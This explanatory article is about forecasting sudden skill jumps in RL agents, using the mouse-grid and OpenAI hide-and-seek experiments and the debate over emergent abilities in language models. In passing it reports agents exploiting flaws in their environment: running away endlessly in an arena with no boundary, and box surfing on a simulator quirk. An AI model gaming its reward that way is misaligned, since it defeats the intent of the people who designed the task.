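# Predicting sudden jumps in the skill of agents trained by reinforcement learning

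## What a forecaster of new skills is asked to predict

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in some environment, often a game, and receives a number, called the reward, that is higher the better it did. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Nobody shows the agent the right moves, so it has to find them by trying different actions.

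Agents trained by reinforcement learning often improve unevenly. They may play millions of games without using a certain strategy, then adopt it in a small fraction of that time. A sudden rise in skill like this is called a jump, and the flat stretch before it is a plateau. Developers want to know in advance when a jump will come, partly to plan their spending and partly for safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that if a little more training can add a new ability, tests on a half-trained system give limited assurance about the finished one.

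### A mouse, some cheese and a neural network

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent on about the simplest game that can produce jumps in skill. A mouse moves one cell at a time on an 11-by-11 grid. It earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the reward shrinks with each move it takes. In the run they use as an illustration, the cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of the games and can be anywhere in the rest.

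An episode is one complete game, from the starting position to the cheese or the time limit. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each position. A neural network stores the policy in its parameters, a large set of numbers. To train the network, the algorithm lets the agent play a batch of episodes, then changes the parameters slightly to make the well-rewarded moves more likely. Each such change is one gradient step. The agent then plays a new batch with the updated policy, and the process repeats.

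The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. This policy leads to the top-left corner from anywhere on the grid, and the cheese is there more often than in any other cell. Later the mouse still headed for the top-left region, but took a route through the cheese where possible. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Each change of policy was quick compared with the plateaus around it. Elliott and colleagues call these changes phase transitions, meaning shifts between qualitatively different policies, which is a stronger claim than that a curve is steep.

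To see any of this, Elliott and colleagues needed checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved at different points in training. They also needed more than one run, because training starts from random parameters and draws random games. A number called the seed fixes all that randomness. They trained with 25 different seeds and kept everything else the same.

The mouse has no opponent, but in many other games the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, a method called self-play. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used self-play to train teams in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, where up to six strategies and counter-strategies appeared one after another. Self-play makes forecasting harder because the problem one side faces depends on what the other side has just learned.

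### Three clocks

A forecaster can date a jump by the number of episodes played, the number of gradient steps, or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If the batch size and the network stay fixed, all three grow roughly in proportion, so the choice between them hardly matters. For example, after 1,000 steps with batches of 50 games, the mouse has played 50,000 games.

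They come apart as soon as somebody changes the setup. A network with twice as many parameters needs roughly twice the arithmetic for each game, so the same game count costs about twice the compute. The batch size has a less obvious effect. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which the parameters should move. A larger one gives a better estimate, so each step achieves more, but only up to a point: once the noise is small compared with the signal, extra games add almost nothing to the step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula for the cost of reaching a given level of performance:

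$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

Here S is the number of gradient steps and E is the number of training examples processed. S_min is the fewest steps that can reach that level, which takes very large batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that can reach it, which takes very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. At that batch size, a run needs 2 S_min steps and 2 E_min examples.

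Suppose, with invented figures, that a skill takes at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million episodes. (For game-playing agents the "examples" are usually single moments of play, but whole games make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The critical batch size is then 1,000 episodes, and the formula gives:

| Episodes per batch | Gradient steps needed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010,000 | 10.1 million |
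| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

When the batch size increases from 10 to 100 episodes, the skill appears after one-ninth as many steps but slightly more games. When it increases from 1,000 to 10,000, the number of steps falls by less than half, while the number of games rises more than fivefold, and the compute rises with it. A claim that some skill "takes 20 million games" is therefore incomplete without the batch size.

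McCandlish and colleagues tested their account on tasks ranging from image recognition to playing Atari games and Dota 2, a team battle game. It predicted the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten, which is accurate enough to warn a forecaster but too rough to convert one measure of training time precisely into another. The account also does not hold for every kind of agent. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) studied agents that learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and found little correlation between the critical batch size and the batch size that worked best.

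### When a skill appears, and whether it appears at all

Baker and colleagues' standard hide-and-seek run took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth strategy. When they varied the batch size, larger batches reduced the number of gradient steps, and so the hours, but the number of episodes barely changed. This pattern held for batches as small as half the standard size, but at a quarter and an eighth, the runs "never converged". The formula predicts that a small batch needs many more steps and slightly fewer episodes, but it doesn't account for runs that fail.

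A forecaster may be asked when a skill will appear in a given run, or how large a run has to be (in network, batch or budget) for the skill to appear at all. People confuse these questions because both produce a plot in which a flat line suddenly climbs. In the plot for the first question, the horizontal axis is time within a single run, while in the plot for the second, each point is a different finished run.

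Much of the debate about sudden skills concerns how ability changes with model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and concludes that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The definition doesn't cover when in training a large model acquires the ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, instead writes ability as a function of the number of gradient steps in one run. Predicting which sizes of model will learn a skill need not help predict when they will learn it, or vice versa. A developer might be certain that a big enough agent will learn to use ramps but not know in which week. Earlier runs might show the week without showing whether a network half the size would ever learn the skill.

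### Sudden is not the same as unpredictable

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write that emergent abilities are intriguing for their sharpness and unpredictability. The two words often appear together, but either property can occur without the other.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Water heated at a known rate comes to the boil | A light bulb burns out |
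| **Gradual** | A bath fills from a steady tap | A river rises over a wet season, to a height nobody could give in spring |

How suddenly something changes depends on the shape of its curve, but even a sudden change can be predictable if the forecaster knows and can measure enough. For example, a two-kilowatt kettle that loses no heat brings a litre of water from 20 °C to boiling in a little under three minutes. The surface looks much the same for most of that time, so someone watching only the surface will find the boil abrupt and hard to foresee. A thermometer and a watch would let them predict when it will happen.

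A forecaster who cannot predict when a skill will appear may still be able to give good odds that it will appear within a given period. Similarly, nobody can predict the hour in which a particular light bulb will fail, but its manufacturer can state quite accurately what share of a thousand bulbs will fail within a year.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses how a single attention head, a component that language models use to draw on earlier words, learns to copy as the amount of training data grows. In a simplified head, copying strengthens smoothly. In the standard kind, it appears all at once and no observable quantity changes beforehand, so the paper calls the onset "intrinsically unpredictable" from such quantities. The paper also derives a formula for the boundary at which copying begins, which may make it possible to calculate when copying will start in this one small component,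 but nobody has a formula like that for an agent that learns to use ramps.

### Three accounts of a jump

What a forecaster should do about a jump depends on where it comes from, and researchers disagree about that.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the way skill is measured creates the apparent jump. Suppose a mouse needs ten correct moves in a row and gets credit only for a perfect route. If it picks the right move 80 percent of the time, it succeeds in 11 percent of games; at 95 percent, it succeeds in 60 percent. A modest, steady improvement in single moves therefore looks like a jump in completed routes. If they are right, a finer measure would show a steady trend that is easy to extrapolate. This surely explains some jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaces right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that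 a model assigns to the correct answer, and still finds a tipping point.

A second view is that the policy really does change, for measurable reasons. The mouse is decent evidence for this. Because the game has only 14,520 positions, Elliott and colleagues could calculate exactly how far each policy fell short of the best possible play. This shortfall dropped in steps even though its calculation involves no threshold. A sceptic could answer that the shortfall depends on whole routes and so multiplies many small probabilities, just as the perfect-route score does. But the researchers also compared the policies' probabilities for each move, and found that the agent stayed close to one policy during a plateau and then moved fairly quickly to another. Their theory describes an idealised learner that switches policy after a certain number of episodes, which depends on how much reward the new policy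 adds and how much more complex it is. They say it is an open problem how closely ordinary training follows this idealised learner.

Chance is the third candidate. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on addition from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into two clusters, with and without the skill. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, even where the curve for a single seed jumped. They compared models of different sizes, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports abrupt and random onsets during training, based on ten seeds at each of five sizes. Runs may not always vary widely. Barez and colleagues cite work by van der Wal and others in which abilities generally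 emerged at similar stages across runs, though some runs differed substantially. All of these results come from language models, and runs of game-playing agents may vary more or less.

These accounts can be true together. Zhao and colleagues, for example, hold that each run really does either learn the skill or fail to, and that luck determines which. Experiments can still test the accounts because each implies a different result. If the jump comes from the measure, a smoother measure should remove it. If the jump has an identifiable cause, changing that cause should move the onset. If the jump depends on luck, changing only the seed should move the onset by a lot.

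### What a usable forecast contains

A forecast can fail only if it specifies a skill, a threshold, a measure of training time, and a probability distribution over the onset, which is the first checkpoint at which the success rate on the skill passes the threshold. "The mouse will soon get much better" specifies none of these, so no result could show it to be wrong.

The forecaster has to set the threshold before the run, or they will be tempted to put it wherever the curve bends. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of language models trained by reinforcement learning, counts a task as acquired once the model succeeds in at least 16 of 128 attempts, or 12.5 percent. An agent whose true success rate is 10 percent will reach 16 successes by luck about one time in five, and testing every checkpoint gives it many chances to do so. With ten times as many attempts and the same 12.5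 percent threshold, the chance at each checkpoint drops below one in a hundred. If checkpoints are saved every million episodes, the forecaster also cannot date the onset of a skill more precisely than that.

A complete forecast for the mouse might read as follows (the numbers are again invented). The skill is walking to the cheese by a shortest route when the cheese is not in the corner. The threshold is success in 90 percent of 1,000 test games. Time is measured in episodes, at a stated batch size and network size. The probability of onset is 10 percent by 200,000 episodes, 50 percent by 400,000 and 85 percent by 2 million, where the budget ends. The remaining 15 percent is the probability that the skill does not appear within the budget. No forecaster should set it to zero, because some hide-and-seek runs never converged.

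A single run can hardly refute a forecast that a skill has a 50% chance of appearing by 400,000 episodes, so testing it takes many runs. With 25 seeds, about 12 or 13 should show the skill by then. If 24 do, the forecast was bad, even though all 24 onsets fell inside the range it allowed. The forecast also has to be made before the runs start. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs is retrospective. Researchers took a finished run, worked out what had changed inside the network, and then searched the saved checkpoints for it.

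## The test case: six strategies in 500 million games of hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek is a good test case because its jumps are easy to see and the researchers, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, recorded what they had expected. They wanted to find out whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools.

### The rules

One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers in a simulated arena. The arena contains two ramps, three to nine boxes (at least three elongated), and walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. An agent can move, grab an object just in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

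A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, nobody earns any reward and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the furniture. After that, each hider receives +1 while the whole team is out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the experiment, early versions of the arena had no boundary, and agents exploited this by running away forever.

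Touching a box or ramp affects an agent's reward only if it changes who can see whom.

All the agents share one policy, which starts from random parameters and receives the agent's team as part of its input. Baker and colleagues trained it by self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in any one update. A second network, the value function, predicts how much reward an agent will collect. PPO uses this network only during training, so its input can include the whole arena, even objects hidden from the agent. The default model has 1.6 million parameters, and the main results come from three seeds.

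### The six stages

At first the hiders run away and the seekers chase them. After about 25 million games, the hiders start to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Another 75 million games later, the seekers bring ramps to the forts and climb in. After only 10 million more games, the hiders learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

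At 380 million games, the seekers find another way in, even though the hiders have locked the ramps. A seeker drags a box to one of the ramps, walks up the ramp, steps onto the box and rides it to the fort. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing. It works because the simulator lets agents move themselves even when they are not standing on the ground, and a box moves with the agent holding it. The hiders then learn to lock all the boxes before they build their fort.

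| Stage | Who changes | New strategy | Games played (millions) | Gap (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both teams | Running and chasing | From the start | – |
| 2 | Hiders | Forts | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | Seekers | Ramps | 100 | 75 |
| 4 | Hiders | Locking the ramps away | 110 | 10 |
| 5 | Seekers | Box surfing | 380 | 270 |
| 6 | Hiders | Locking all the boxes | 458 | 78 |

The timing of the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. It puts box surfing at almost 390 million games, slightly later than the table does. Baker told Inverse, an online magazine, that the games took less than five days.

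These dates are less precise than they look. Adding up the gaps puts ramp defence at 110 million games, but the standard run in the batch-size experiment took 132.3 million to reach it. The difference of 22 million games is twice the gap between ramp use and ramp defence. Baker and colleagues don't explain it. It could come from rounding, different seeds, or a stricter criterion for reaching a stage, since they don't define the stages by a threshold success rate.

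### A forecast from the end of stage 4

A forecaster who joined the project at 110 million games, just after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away, would have to predict whether another strategy would appear and, if so, when.

The researchers reasonably believed that ramp defence would be the last stage, since the hiders had apparently taken away the only tool that could get a seeker into a fort. The first four strategies had not surprised them, according to Quanta Magazine, but box surfing did.

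A forecaster who expects the series to continue has three gaps to work with: 25, 75 and 10 million games. Their average is 37 million, which puts the next strategy at about 147 million. Three gaps are too few to pin down an average, though, so a careful forecaster would give a range. One textbook way to do this is to assume that new strategies arrive at random at some constant rate, and to start with no opinion about what the rate is. Having seen three arrivals in 110 million games, the forecaster then gets the following probability that the next gap is longer than t million games:

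$$P(\text{gap}>t)=\left(\frac{110}{110+t}\right)^{3}$$

This gives a 50 percent chance of a new strategy within 29 million games and a 90 percent chance within 127 million. The chance of a gap of 270 million games or more is 2.4 percent. So the forecast fails badly, even though it allows for uncertainty about the rate.

Updating the formula's estimate during training doesn't help much. As long as nothing new happens, the formula places the even-odds point 26 percent beyond the number of games played so far. At 200 million games it gives 252 million, and at 300 million, 378 million. The second figure is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because the formula contains no information about boxes, ramps or seekers.

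The assumption of a constant rate is wrong because each gap measures how long the agents took to solve a different problem. By the time the hiders needed to lock ramps, they had been moving and locking boxes for tens of millions of games, so they probably had little left to learn. To box surf, a seeker must take a box to the edge of the arena, which is the wrong direction for seeing hiders, and then do several more things in the right order before any of it leads to a reward.

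In the table, the seekers' two inventions took 75 and 270 million games, while the hiders' replies took 10 and 78 million respectively. Perhaps replies generally come faster because the pressure to find one starts as soon as the strategy it counters appears. Two pairs are very little evidence for this, and a forecaster at the end of stage 4 would have had only one.

### What moved the dates

Baker and colleagues also changed parts of the setup and looked at how far the agents got. These experiments are more useful to a forecaster than the gaps, because they show what the dates depend on.

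Batch size hardly changed the number of games needed, except that runs with the two smallest batches (16,000 and 8,000 chunks of ten time steps, compared with the standard 64,000) did not converge. According to OpenAI's web page about the experiment, those runs did not reach stage 4 "in the allotted number of episodes", so they might have reached it with more.

The design of the networks also affected how far and how fast the agents progressed. When the value function received only the agent's own observations, the agents never got past ramp use with the same amount of compute. When each agent had its own policy parameters, all six stages still appeared, but after more games. Baker and colleagues also replaced self-attention, a component that lets the network relate objects to one another, with a simpler way of combining them. The simpler network needed more games but slightly fewer hours.

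A forecaster might expect a simpler game to speed things up. Baker and colleagues made theirs simpler by removing randomness, and found fewer strategies:

| Players per team | Boxes | Walls | Starting positions | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | None | Random | 4 |
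| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | None | Random | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Random | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | None | Fixed | 2 |

Without walls, full teams went through two fewer stages and single players four fewer. Reducing the team size made no difference as long as there were walls. In two of the versions with only two stages, the hiders ran away carrying boxes as shields instead of building forts. The table counts stages and not games, so it doesn't show whether a missing strategy would have appeared later.

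Baker and colleagues report that two seemingly minor changes to the game, altering the minimum number of elongated boxes and giving each agent its own locks instead of team locks, can "drastically increase" the amount of play needed. They give no figures for these changes, but they do for some variants of the game that include food.

In one variant, hiders earn extra reward by eating a pellet while hidden. Each time they eat it, a new one appears elsewhere in a central square, so the best plan is to build a fort around the whole square. When the square was one-sixth as wide as the arena, the hiders learned this after 15 billion samples of play. Widening it to one-fifth tripled the training needed, to 45 billion samples. At one-quarter, they built only a small fort and ignored the food.

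In another variant, the hiders had to keep the seekers away from 50 food pellets. The researchers hoped the hiders would build one large fort around the food. After about 70 billion samples, the hiders instead learned to push the frozen seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. This took half as long when the researchers dropped a penalty for hiders who stood too close to the wall, and twice as long when the penalty applied throughout the game. So even a forecaster who had guessed the strategy could have been wrong by a factor of four about how much training it would take, depending on how the penalty was applied.

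The training method can change when jumps in skill happen, even if the game stays the same. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors. The first player earns a reward only by winning n rounds in a row, and any draw or loss ends the game. With random play, the chance of earning the reward in a game is one in 3ⁿ, or one in 59,049 for ten rounds. If training starts from the last round and works backwards, each round can be learned separately, and the total amount of play needed grows only in proportion to n.

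Chen and colleagues turned this into a general method. It stores positions that the agents have visited and starts many games from those where the predicted reward is still changing or uncertain. They tested it on a simpler form of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues had also used. This version has one room, two boxes and a ramp, and four of the six stages appear in it. Their agents went through all four with half as much play as agents trained by ordinary self-play.

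### What the curves showed

The reward curve is a poor guide to predicting box surfing, although it is the most obvious training curve to watch. One team's gain is the other's loss, so the curve shows which team is ahead and can stay flat while both improve. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they had discovered how to stop box surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

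An Elo rating measures playing strength from the results of games between different versions of the agents. It would show whether they were still improving but, as Baker and colleagues point out, not whether the improvement came from a new strategy or from refining an old one.

They therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, during the preparation phase and afterwards. These statistics reflect several of the stages well. When the hiders learn to build forts, they move and lock many more boxes during preparation. When the seekers learn to use ramps, ramp movement increases in the main part of the game. Box surfing, however, which surprised the researchers, produced only "a slight increase" in box movement. This was one of the smallest changes, and someone who had never heard of box surfing would have had little reason to think it important. The statistics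 also record how far an object moved but not in which direction, so they don't distinguish a box on its way to a locked ramp from one on its way to a fort.

Baker and colleagues also proposed measuring progress by letting the agents train a little on each of five separate tests. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents whose earlier training had rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations.

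| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than training on unfamiliar situations |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it, go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
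| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slower |

The last row stands out because agents that had built forts in hide-and-seek learned to build a shelter more slowly than agents that had never touched a box. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills are too entangled with the rest of what the network has learned for a little extra training to separate them for use in other tasks.

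The researchers also tested copies of the agents from each of the six stages. On lock and return, performance rose with every stage, and the final copy did 20 percent better than the first. On object counting, the stage 1 copies did excellently, but later copies did worse. On the two construction tests, copies from stage 1, when the agents did not yet use tools, did about as well as the rest. A forecaster therefore could not have used those two tests to estimate how close the agents were to building their first fort or to box surfing.

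### The same tools after fifty games

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) put a very different kind of agent into a version of the game. The agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model already trained on a vast amount of text and other data. It sees the arena through first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the hider and the seeker each review what they did and add lessons to an initially empty set of notes, which they can consult in later rounds.

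In the run that Chi and colleagues describe, hiders used panels to build a shelter by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10. Shelters therefore took at most 20 games and ramps at most 50, compared with 25 million and 100 million in 2019. One seeker jumped from its ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

Comparing the two numbers is unfair in several ways, so dividing one by the other does not show that the new agent learns a million times faster. Chi and colleagues warn in the body of their work that the figures do not form a direct ratio of learning efficiency, but readers could easily take them that way from the summary, which sets "just 4 rounds" beside millions for conventional reinforcement learning.

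Most of the differences between the two experiments favour the new agent. It already knew what ramps and walls are for, while the 2019 agents had to learn this by trial and error. It may even have known the strategies, since accounts of the 2019 experiment have been public for years and could well be in its training data. The game count excludes that earlier training, and each game takes far more computation with a large model than with a network of 1.6 million parameters. The new game was also easier to organise, with one hider who sets up the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Finally, the results come from a single run, and the milestones record only that an agent did something by a certain round, not how often it succeeded. The 2019 agents may well have built an occasional fort long before 25 million games.

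The new agent's task was harder in one respect because it worked from images, while the 2019 agents received the positions and speeds of the objects in view as numbers.

For these reasons, the size of the difference is meaningless, but its existence shows that learning to build a fort does not inherently take 25 million games, since one agent did it in 20. The 25 million figure applies to a small network with random initial parameters, trained by PPO at a certain batch size in an arena with walls. It is almost no help in predicting how many games an agent with different initial knowledge would need. Games are not even a comparable unit for the two agents, because the new one keeps its lessons in its notes and takes no gradient steps during the games. Chi and colleagues give no game counts for ramp defence or box surfing, so nobody yet knows how many games this kind of agent would need to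 discover box surfing, which took its predecessors 380 million.

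## Choosing a measure that can show gradual progress

None of the measures that Baker and colleagues tracked gave much warning of box surfing. A measure can also mislead by showing a jump when the agent has been improving steadily. A forecaster who understands how this happens can often choose a better measure before training starts.

### Twenty steps in a row

All-or-nothing scoring made steady improvement look like a jump in the example of the mouse that needed ten correct moves. The effect is stronger for longer tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent fails if it makes a single mistake. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰.

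| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task | Average steps completed before a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 82% | 18.0 |

As the agent's success rate on each step rises from 50 to 80 percent, its success rate on the whole task barely changes. As the per-step rate rises from 90 to 99 percent, the whole-task rate rises by 70 percentage points. The values in the last column start to rise much earlier.

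A small test makes the plateau look even flatter. If the agent succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time, there is a 92 percent chance that 100 test games contain no successes, which may lead the forecaster to conclude that the agent has learned nothing.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of language models, estimates how much later a skill becomes visible when k things must all be right. If the error rate on each one falls as a power α of the model's scale, the required scale grows by a factor of

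$$k^{1/\alpha}$$

The same reasoning applies to an agent if its error rate falls as a power of the number of games it plays. If playing four times as many games halves the error rate, then α is one-half, and the 20-step task needs about 20², or 400, times as many games as a single step to reach the same high success rate. A forecaster who knows α can calculate this delay.

### Steady gains in playing strength

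Games against an opponent can produce the same illusion. The Elo system turns the difference between two players' ratings, D, into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 9 percent. The expected score rises to 50 percent at equal ratings and 91 percent at 400 points above the opponent.

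If an agent's rating starts 1,200 points below a fixed opponent's and rises by 100 points per million games, its expected score is 0.1 percent at the start, 9 percent after 8 million games and 91 percent after 16 million. The rating rises at a constant rate, but nearly all the increase in expected score comes in the second half.

A forecaster can also use the formula to estimate the rating gap from the agent's score. If the agent scores 1 percent after 4 million games and 3 percent after 6 million, it has gone from about 800 points behind its opponent to about 600. At that rate, it will match its opponent after 12 million games in total. The forecast holds only if the rating keeps rising at the same rate, and a newly discovered strategy could easily change that rate.

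The formula also explains why reward can stay flat in self-play. The expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings, so it doesn't change if both sides gain 1,000 points. In a symmetric game, an agent that plays an exact copy of itself averages 50 percent whether it moves at random or plays like an expert. Its score shows progress only against an opponent that stays the same.

### The same curve on two time axes

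Suppose an agent's success rate rises by 10 percentage points every 100 million games, until it reaches 100 percent after a billion. Plotted against the number of games on a linear axis, this is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, each centimetre multiplies the number of games by the same factor. If that axis runs from 1 million to 1 billion games, the 100 million mark is two-thirds of the way across, so the curve rises only from 0.1 to 10 percent over the first two-thirds of the plot and then from 10 to 100 percent in the last third.

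If an agent's skill rises by the same amount each time the number of games it has played grows tenfold, its learning curve is straight when games are plotted on a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the same agent seems to leap ahead at the start and then stall.

Comparing lengths of time avoids the problem, because the choice of axis doesn't affect them. In the example with steady gains, the rise from 10 to 100 percent takes nine times as long as the rise from 0 to 10 percent, so it isn't a jump, however steep it looks.

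### The dispute over language models

The argument that measures create jumps became prominent in research on language models, which produce text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* listed dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then scored much higher at 13 billion parameters.

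"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" raised the possibility that all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual improvement. On six tasks, it also measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss improved with model size even among small models whose scores were near chance. But the paper called scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on many classification tasks, where the model only has to pick the right category.

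Schaeffer and colleagues drew testable predictions from this possibility. Their model is the 20-step calculation with tokens in place of steps. The chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with model size, and the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly the one-token chance raised to the power L. They admit that errors on different tokens are not really independent.

The researchers then gave GPT-3 models pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply and pairs of four-digit numbers to add. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump as the models got larger. The researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of changes needed to make an answer correct, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.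 The gap between the two largest models, which had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, may also have made the jump look steeper.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under one of two measures. One gave credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the option the model rated most probable was correct. This figure is weaker evidence that the measures caused the jumps than it looks, because many jumps would appear under a popular measure even if it caused none of them.

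A better test scored the same models on the same tasks with a different measure. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a certain cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire a new ability. This proves that a measure can create a jump, but not that measures created all the jumps in the literature, and the researchers say they are not claiming this.

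*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, shows that the statistic used to search BIG-Bench for jumps can miss an obvious one. In its example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, from smallest to largest. The statistic divides the full range of scores, 85 points, by a typical difference between neighbouring models, here 10 points. The result, 8.5, is too low to count as a jump, even though the largest model scored 70 points more than the next largest. The survey also lists tasks on which jumps remain under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

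### Jumps that survive a continuous measure

Some abilities require a model of at least a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard kind of language model, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. The result is good evidence that too few layers prevent a model from learning the task, but it does not show when a model with enough layers will learn it.

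Zhao and colleagues found that runs with different seeds split into successes and failures, and they checked whether their scoring had caused the split. For the addition task, they replaced exact-match accuracy with the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously. The two clusters remained. However, one bad digit can still give an answer a poor score, so this check alone doesn't rule out the scoring as the cause.

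They also tested a language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, randomly reset the final attention layer and output layer of each, and trained them on a mixture of multiple-choice questions and news. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies failed to answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the copies split into two clusters, and above 20 percent all 80 performed at about the level of guessing or better. The clusters at 10 percent were also visible in the ordinary loss on the questions. In some of the other experiments, clusters were visible in the loss but not in accuracy.

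These results compare finished runs, but evidence from within a run is more useful for predicting when an agent will acquire a skill. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports evidence of this kind. On two sets of exam questions, one English and one Chinese, models in training began to improve by every measure, including the Brier score, once their general loss on text had fallen below a certain value. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the new definition that followed, which calls an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Loss is easy to monitor during training, but the researchers found this tipping point by looking at completed curves.

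*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary statistics, changed abruptly at the same time. One badly chosen measure is unlikely to explain this, although measures of the same model's behaviour are not fully independent. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* cites further cases in which models were trained on algorithmic tasks and their training loss, a continuous measure, plateaued and then dropped suddenly.

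A continuous measure can also hide a jump by averaging over too many skills. Barez and colleagues describe a score that Olsson and others built to isolate one skill, the use of earlier text to predict what comes next. It compares a model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. If the model benefits from the extra text, the later loss should be lower. This score changed abruptly during a short stretch of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. An agent's total reward also averages over many skills, so it can rise smoothly even when individual skills change suddenly.

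Since the choice of measure explains some jumps and not others, a forecaster has to check each skill separately.

### What changes for agents

A smoother measure helps forecast an agent's skill only if someone could have chosen it beforehand and known what value it had to reach. The 20-step task meets both conditions, because the steps are known and the whole-task success rate reaches 50 percent when the success rate per step is 96.6 percent. Box surfing meets neither condition, because nobody had imagined the strategy beforehand and so nobody could have scored its steps.

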